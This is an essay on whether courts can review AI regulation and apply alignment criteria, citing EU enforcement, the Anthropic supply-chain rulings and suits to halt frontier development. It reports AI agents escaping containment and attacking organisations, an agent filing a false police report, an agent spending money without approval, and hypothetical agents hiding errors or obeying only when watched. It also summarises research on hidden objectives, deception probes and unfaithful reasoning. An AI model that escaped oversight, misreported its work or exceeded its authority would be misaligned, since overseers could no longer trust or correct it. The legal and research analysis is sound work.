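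Suppose the Commission concludes from a trial that an AI model gives novices dangerous help with biology. Judges could ask whether the Commission tested the version that the company released, whether it ignored a larger study with the opposite result, and whether success at harmless tasks can support a conclusion about weapons. They would not rerun the trial or choose between two defensible readings of its results. The company's better argument is therefore that the Commission's evidence has a gap, because showing that another expert would have reached a different conclusion is unlikely to be enough.

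The Court's unlimited jurisdiction over fines goes further, because the judges can replace the Commission's amount with their own. They cannot use this power to rewrite the finding of breach. If they accept the finding but consider the breach less serious than the Commission did, they can reduce the fine. If they annul the finding, they annul the fine too.

American courts distinguish more sharply between scientific and legal questions. In *Baltimore Gas v NRDC* (1983), environmentalists challenged the US nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently stored waste would release nothing harmful. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption because a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. In *Loper Bright v Raimondo* (2024), herring fishers challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats.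 The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, ending 40 years of deference to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws.

A US court would therefore decide for itself whether a law on AI testing covers a given model, but would be slow to reject an agency's estimate of how dangerous the model is. Open-ended wording is harder to classify as a question of law or of fact. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court recognised that Congress may use words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" to give an agency some flexibility. If a statute required "appropriate" testing and left the details to an agency, the judge would decide the limits of the agency's discretion, then check whether it had acted sensibly within them.

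### The European Commission and the escaped agents

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission's first major case may concern two sets of incidents from that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

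The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

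The first dispute would probably be a legal one, over whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers question whether it does. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The companies would rely on the exclusion, and the Commission could answer that Article 55 would make little sense if it covered nothing that happens in a laboratory. The exclusion would be harder to invoke if the models were already on sale.

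The exclusion in Article 2 does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as something a developer sets up to collect data, so an accident in which an agent breaks out and attacks a real company does not fit the definition well, even though the agent is acting in the real world.

Timing could cause another dispute. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine their developers began only in August 2026. OpenAI disclosed its incident before the power began, so it could argue that the Commission cannot use it to punish earlier conduct. The Commission might reply that a poor risk assessment is a continuing breach if the company had not corrected it by August 2026.

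The EU judges would decide these legal points without deferring to the Commission. They would be more cautious in reviewing whether the companies had contained their agents well enough. They could use the logs to check how an agent got out and whether earlier tests had shown that it might, and they could check whether the Commission had considered the company's precautions. They would probably not decide for themselves how strong the containment should have been.

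California's law might not even have required a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, which hacking a company usually would not, and late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. The developer would still have to report a model that deceived it to get around its controls, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

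### Two rulings on Anthropic

Two American courts reviewed the same government decision about an AI developer in 2026 and reached opposite results. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

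| | Federal trial court in California, August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the statute? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What did the government need? | A basis for suspecting covert sabotage | A risk that Anthropic would manipulate how Claude works, whatever its motive |
| Which technical facts mattered most? | Whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery, or would poison an update | Whether Anthropic had built in restrictions that could block government tasks |
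| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the government's technical claims in some detail. In a four-page memo, the Pentagon had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin found that nothing in the official record explained how it could do so. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new model before use.

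The government then argued instead that the real danger was a poisoned update. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try that, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would. The government had asked her to be "most deferential", the standard from *Baltimore Gas*, but she held that even the greatest deference could not make up for the missing evidence. Because the government had offered almost no technical evidence, she did not need to run a test or choose between experts.

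In an April order, the D.C. Circuit appeals court also asked whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. But at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the concern about a real-time "kill switch", because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

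His majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for the designation. Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing some tasks for government users. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, the majority held that "manipulate" does not imply a bad motive and that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". That reading made it a much weaker defence that Anthropic could not reach a model after delivery, because the restrictions were already in the model.

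The statutes' wording explains much, but not all, of the difference. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, read the same statute as the majority and concluded that it covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion. The courts also disagreed about the government's motives. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, while the appeals court found that it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

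Interested parties have criticized both rulings. CCIA, which had sought to support Anthropic in court, warns that a supplier could now be treated as a security risk for openly insisting on contract terms. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, which Lin accepted the Pentagon was free to do. It is weaker as evidence of sabotage, which was the question under the statute she was applying.

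On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the government would need evidence of a risk of deliberate subversion, and it would matter again what Anthropic can do to a model after delivery.

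## Can alignment criteria be made fit for a court to decide?

Alignment criteria are requirements about what an AI system aims at or how it is disposed to act, such as being honest or accepting correction. Some proposed rules would require judges to decide what a model is trying to do, whereas in the Anthropic cases they had to decide what a company could do to its model.

Suppose the hospital replaces its triage tool with an AI agent that also sends out ambulances and writes a monthly report on its own mistakes. Besides a low error rate, the hospital will want the agent to report mistakes that make it look bad, and to stop when a dispatcher tells it to, even in an emergency that nobody thought to test.

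### What makes a question fit for a court

The best-known test of whether a question is justiciable comes from American election cases. In *Baker v Carr* (1962), voters complained that Tennessee had not redrawn its electoral districts since 1901, although many people had since moved to the cities. The US Supreme Court let the case go ahead, but listed signs that a question belongs to the other branches of government, including a lack of "judicially discoverable and manageable standards" for deciding it.

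In *Rucho v Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered districts that politicians in North Carolina and Maryland had drawn to favour their own parties. For North Carolina, an expert had a computer draw 3,000 maps by neutral criteria, and every one would have given the Democrats at least one more seat than the official map. The expert's measurements were good, but five of the nine judges held that federal courts could not decide such cases, because they saw no legal basis for saying how much partisanship is too much. The four dissenters answered that lower courts had already found workable tests.

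Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave a different reason for keeping some problems out of court. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he described a woman who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". The value of each painting to a museum depends on which others it gets, so a judge cannot hear arguments about one painting at a time. Fuller called problems with many interlocking parts "polycentric", and accepted that most disputes are polycentric to some degree. AI training is clearly polycentric, because a model that learns to refuse more dangerous requests may also refuse more harmless ones. If a court orders a developer to correct one tendency, the correction may change others that nobody raised in court.

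American courts also strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they prohibit. In *Kolender v Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected a California law that required people stopped by police to show "credible and reliable" identification, because the police could decide what that meant. A law that made it a crime to release a "misaligned" model would probably fail too. Courts are less strict about vague laws that carry civil penalties.

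None of this would normally stop an ordinary damages claim. A dispute between a hospital and its supplier seldom intrudes on the work of elected politicians. The judge awards money for one past accident and does not have to redesign the agent. The vagueness doctrine does not prevent courts from applying "reasonable care" in negligence claims.

A contract claim could also fail because the promise is too vague to enforce. In *Scammell v Ouston* (1941), the House of Lords refused to enforce an agreement to sell a van "on hire-purchase terms", because such terms varied widely and nobody could tell which ones the parties had meant. A bare promise that an agent will be "aligned" might fail for the same reason, although judges try hard to give business agreements a meaning.

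### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. A court can decide whether a system met a criterion only if it has a test that it can apply to evidence.
2. Alignment concerns what a system aims at, including in situations it has not yet met.
3. No present test establishes what a system aims at.
4. So a court cannot decide whether a system is aligned.

A court needs a test, but the test can be loose. Judges apply "reasonable" without a formula, and "reasonably practicable" became usable gradually, as courts decided cases. Dickinson defends this gradual method against calls for new laws on AI, arguing that "fraud is still fraud" whatever technology someone uses to commit it.

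A court can also fall back on the burden of proof, so it never has to leave a case undecided. But this works badly if nobody can establish a system's aims, because the side with the burden will always lose, whether it is a customer who has to prove misalignment or a supplier that has to prove alignment. Some of the states suing OpenAI want to restrict self-improving models until someone demonstrates their alignment. If nobody can, that restriction could amount to a ban.

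A drafter can try to avoid the question of aims by requiring specific conduct. For example, "The agent shall list every ambulance that arrived late" captures part of honesty, and the hospital can check it against its own records. Such a requirement no longer seems to be an alignment criterion, since people worry about a system's aims precisely because they cannot list everything a capable system might do. Even so, a list of specific duties may cover most of the disputes that reach a court.

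The claim that no test establishes a system's aims holds much better for a finding that a system is aligned than for a finding that it failed in a particular way. An agent that has filed only honest reports could still file a dishonest one later, but a few dishonest reports can prove that it isn't always honest. Suppose the agent's logs show that it found 14 late arrivals, deleted all of them from its monthly report and kept every early one. The supplier might blame a bug, but a bug would be unlikely to remove only the late arrivals.

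### Inferring aims from conduct

Courts have long inferred what people intended from what they did. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors had borrowed money from the public, saying it was to expand the business when they really wanted it to pay off debts. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and the directors lost.

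Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts treat an AI system's observable goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Courts would use this evidence to trace blame to the people who built, adapted or used the system, without making the AI a legal person. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. A court could use the proxies to show that the copying was part of a plan rather than an accident, but it would need other evidence to show whether the developer should have expected the plan.

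The sceptic can answer that judges know from experience how people with a motive behave, but have no similar experience with neural networks. A developer can also train a model on thousands of tests, and the model may recognise the next one. And Bowen only had to decide what the directors had wanted on one occasion, not how they would behave in future.

Courts sometimes predict behaviour, though not always well. In *Barefoot v Estelle* (1983), a Texas jury had to decide whether a convicted murderer would probably be violent again. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him said he would. The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times out of three, but the Court allowed the evidence, and Texas executed him. The fact that a judge can give an answer about a model's future behaviour is therefore a poor reason to trust that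 answer.

### Why a chatbot test is not a crash test

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) supports the sceptic on scientific grounds. It argues that deep learning, unlike crash testing and drug research, has no causal theory that connects test results to later behaviour. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will probably protect them at 30 km/h too, because a slower car decelerates less and the force on it is smaller. Researchers who run drug trials similarly use biological theory to choose which patients to include.

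In one example, a regulator tests whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests from children, but every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help", and none of the safe ones do. A model that had only learned to refuse requests containing "help" would pass, but it might then answer the request "provide instructions for building a bomb". Mathematical proof does little to solve this problem, because even checking that a large language model will start every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, is computationally intractable in general.

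An expert who draws 3,000 emergency calls at random from real use can estimate a model's error rate on similar calls without knowing how the model works. Similarly, doctors prescribed lithium for decades based on trials, without a settled explanation of how it helps. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far, for ordinary performance, when they conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour.

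But a random sample supports conclusions only about cases like those in the sample. If the callers change, or the model can tell the sample from real use, the estimate may no longer hold. The argument is therefore strong against the claim that an agent will accept correction in a kind of emergency it has never faced, though weak against the claim that it ranks 99% of calls correctly.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by adding ordinary software. A short program can capitalise every sentence after the model has written it, and the hospital's payment system can refuse any order above €500, whatever the agent's goal. An expert can check that limit by reading a few lines of code. A court can therefore enforce a limit on a system's actions much more easily than a rule about its goals.

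Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval for high-risk uses. That may be sensible, but a court would then have to decide whether the approval was real, as it would for the nurse who has fifteen seconds per call.

### Evidence from inside a model

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model instead of only reading its answers. Their work is starting to produce evidence about the model's aims, but that evidence could not yet decide a case on its own.

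In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim of pleasing the system that scored its answers, even at the user's expense. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, failed. An expert witness who has to investigate a model's aims should therefore ask for access to its internals and training data as well as the ability to rerun it.

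Other researchers train a probe, a simple statistical detector that reads a model's internal signals. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reported a probe that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when they set it to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chats. Even with that accuracy, most flags would be wrong if dishonesty is rare. Suppose the hospital's agent writes 100,000 log entries, of which 100 are dishonest, and the probe catches 97 of these. It also wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 honest entries, so only about 9% of the flagged entries are dishonest. A single flag would therefore prove very little, but the flags would help an expert choose which entries to compare with the ambulances' GPS records.

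A model's written reasoning is easier for a judge to follow, but it can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time.

*AuditBench* (2026) let researchers compare methods on a larger collection of models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, in 56 models. An AI investigator sometimes benefited from tools that read a model's internals, but it did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts. Tests on such collections could provide the error rates that American courts look for under *Daubert*. It is still unclear whether an aim that arose by accident in training is as easy to find as one that researchers planted.

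In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) concludes that interpretability "cannot bear the evidentiary weight that tort adjudication demands". That is probably right if interpretability is the only evidence. But if the agent's logs already show that it removed bad news from its reports, an interpretability probe that reacts to the same entries would make an innocent explanation harder to believe.

### Five kinds of criterion

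Drafters can choose among several kinds of alignment criterion. This table ranks them from the easiest for a court to apply to the hardest.

| Kind of criterion | Sample clause for the hospital's agent | Evidence needed | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a named test | "The agent shall report at least 98% of the errors planted in Test H." | The saved model, the test and its scoring rules | Whether the supplier tested the right version and scored it correctly |
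| Required process | "An independent team shall spend 20 days searching for hidden aims before each update." | Contracts, time records and the team's report | Whether the team was independent and had enough access |
| Comparison with other systems or people | "The agent shall leave out no larger a share of its errors than human dispatchers do." | Matching records of errors by the agent and by people | Which dispatchers to compare, and how to count errors nobody reported |
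| Claim about the system's aims | "The agent shall not seek to avoid correction." | Logs, varied tests and signals inside the model | Whether the agent resisted an order or misunderstood it |
| Conformity with human values | "The agent shall act in accordance with human values." | Unclear, because the clause does not identify the values | Whose values count, and what to do when they conflict |

The criteria that are easiest for a court to apply are also the furthest from what the hospital wants. An agent can score 98% on Test H and still behave badly elsewhere, and an independent team can search for 20 days without finding the bad behavior.

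A drafter can make a clause about aims easier to apply by describing the behaviour that would reveal the aim. For example, the clause could require the agent to stop within two seconds of an order and to take no step that makes a later order less likely to work. An expert can test both requirements and search the logs for breaches. However, an agent that complies for now while waiting for a better opportunity to disobey would still meet them.

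The clause about human values has the same weakness as the claims in *Rucho*. Suppose the agent must send its only ambulance to either a child or two elderly patients. People disagree about the right choice, and the contract gives the judge no basis for preferring one view. A judge could apply a narrower clause that refers to values a legislature has written into law, such as the ban on racial discrimination.

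A supplier may also meet any criterion that a court can measure without improving what the criterion was supposed to measure. Suppose all the planted errors in Test H are wrong addresses, and the supplier trains the agent until it reports 99% of them, up from 80%. Most real errors are slow decisions, and the agent still reports only 60% of those. The supplier has kept its promise, but the hospital now trusts the monthly reports more than it should. The hospital could keep the test secret and change it every year. As with any benchmark, it should also ask for a promise about errors in real use.

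### What would a reasonable AI do?

In negligence cases, courts often judge defendants without asking what was in their minds. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack that caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had used his best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of an ordinary careful person. Several scholars want to judge AI by a similarly external standard.

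Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, suggests in *Reasonable AI* (2025) that an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the average actor doing the same thing. This test measures results, so it needs no theory of the system's aims. If human dispatchers make a fatal error in 4 of every 100,000 calls and an AI agent does so in 3, the agent passes.

But the family of someone the agent killed might lose their case even if no human would have made that error. The figures are also hard to obtain. By the usual statistical standards, an expert would need about 5.5 million calls handled by people and as many handled by the agent to tell these two rates apart reliably. Tasks that people have never done have no human average. The test is weakest for the risks that worry alignment researchers most, because a system that will one day cause a disaster may have a perfect record until then.

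Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard" instead looks at how the developer built the system. An agent would need four features:

- **Confirmation gates**, so that it describes any high-risk action and gets approval first.
- **Honest signs of uncertainty**, including sources and confidence levels.
- **Regular checks** that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- **Tamper-evident logs** of its instructions, actions and approvals.

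One of Yao's examples comes from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He later paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Under Yao's standard, the court would check whether the agent had described the payment and asked him first. The log should show this, and if the company that controlled the log failed to keep it, the court could assume that the missing record was unfavorable to the company.

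Yao also offers a way to tell whether an agent pursued the user's goal by a bad method or pursued a different goal. In the Davos case, the sponsorship was still a means of getting Heyneman to the event. If no chain of logged steps connects a harmful action to anything the user wanted, Yao would treat the agent as having substituted its own goal, and would hold the developer strictly liable. A court could then use the logs to decide which goal the agent pursued. This test works less well if the logged reasons are not the agent's real ones, and the experiment with hints suggests they may not be.

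The standard avoids much of the technical argument because a court can usually tell whether a confirmation gate exists, but the court will find it harder to tell whether the gate helps. If the agent asks a dispatcher to approve 300 actions per shift, the dispatcher will probably approve nearly all of them. Yao requires only "proportionate" checks on the agent's goal, which is another open clause. A developer could also build all four features around a model with dangerous aims, and the features would limit the damage only if the model never got around them.

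### Safety cases and AI that follows the law

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore oil platforms to write safety cases. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, adapts the method to advanced AI. A developer might argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it if it tried, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try.

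Only the argument from trustworthiness depends directly on the system's aims. If the supplier argues that separate software prevents the agent from cancelling a dispatcher's order, the hospital's expert can try to break that software. A safety case also helps a judge see which claim the experts dispute. If it relies on a test that the model could recognise, for example, the other side can challenge that step alone.

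A well-formatted safety case can still contain a bad argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They had left about 40% of the hazards open. A court should therefore treat a safety case as the developer's own argument and check the evidence behind its most important claims.

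Another proposal uses rules that courts already apply. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their users tell them to. It also argues that the law should treat agents as having legal duties, without necessarily giving them rights. If an agent enters another company's computers without permission, a judge can ask whether a person who did the same would have broken the law.

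This would cover some of the most serious misconduct, but many harmful acts are legal. There may be no law against the hospital's agent putting its worst month in a footnote. Some crimes, such as fraud, also depend on intent, so a court would again have to determine the agent's aims. And an agent that obeys the law only when it expects someone to notice would do well on most compliance tests.

### The suit to halt frontier development

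On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the groups want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. The groups also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI.

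The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful, including developing AI that improves itself and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

Courts are well suited to decide some of these questions. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents escaped in OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face, that the company took days to notice, and that an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Experts can check such claims against logs, and computer misuse laws already define unauthorised access.

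The groups also quote the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. These statements are good evidence that the company knew of a danger, but weak evidence of its size, because nobody can calculate an error rate for Amodei's 25%.

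Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, points out that proving a serious risk is different from proving that the law lets a court suspend development. He also thinks the nonprofits confuse incomplete understanding with a lack of control. Nobody can fully predict how an aircraft or a medicine will behave, but people can limit and monitor the risks. The nonprofits could reply that the July escape is evidence of poor monitoring as well as poor understanding.

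The judge may never reach that argument, because a private group can sue under this law only if the practice cost it money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from an association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The AI companies will probably answer that these groups chose to campaign on AI.

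*Rucho* limits federal courts, so it does not prevent a California court from applying state law. But California judges can refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if granting it would require them to decide complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. An appeal court did so in *Desert Healthcare District v PacifiCare* (2001), a dispute about how a health insurer paid for hospital care. Fuller's concern about interlocking problems also applies here, because a halt would affect businesses, patients and governments that are not parties to the case. The groups can respond that many injunctions affect outsiders, and that California's legislature gave courts the power to stop unlawful business practices.

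If the judge ordered a halt, someone would have to define "more capable". A new model might be better at programming and worse at biology, and an old model can often solve harder problems if it has more computing time. A list of named tests would make the order easier to enforce, but a developer could then improve abilities the list left out. "Autonomously" is also hard to define. If an AI system plans 50 experiments a day and a researcher approves each in ten seconds, the judge would have to decide who is directing the research.

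On 28 September, Florida asked a court for a narrower order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state argued that OpenAI's leaders had themselves "asked the government to tie them to the mast". The judge could turn this request into a required process by specifying who checks the guardrails and what access they get, but would still have to decide, or let the checkers decide, which guardrails are good enough.

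Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that Florida's motion was still pending in November. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the pause makes an injunction unnecessary, and Florida could argue that a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

In San Francisco, the judge could also order less than the groups want. The companies might have to test their agents without internet access, log every escape attempt and report any escape within a day. An expert could check compliance without knowing any model's goals. The groups would probably object that such an order guards mainly against the kind of escape that has already happened.
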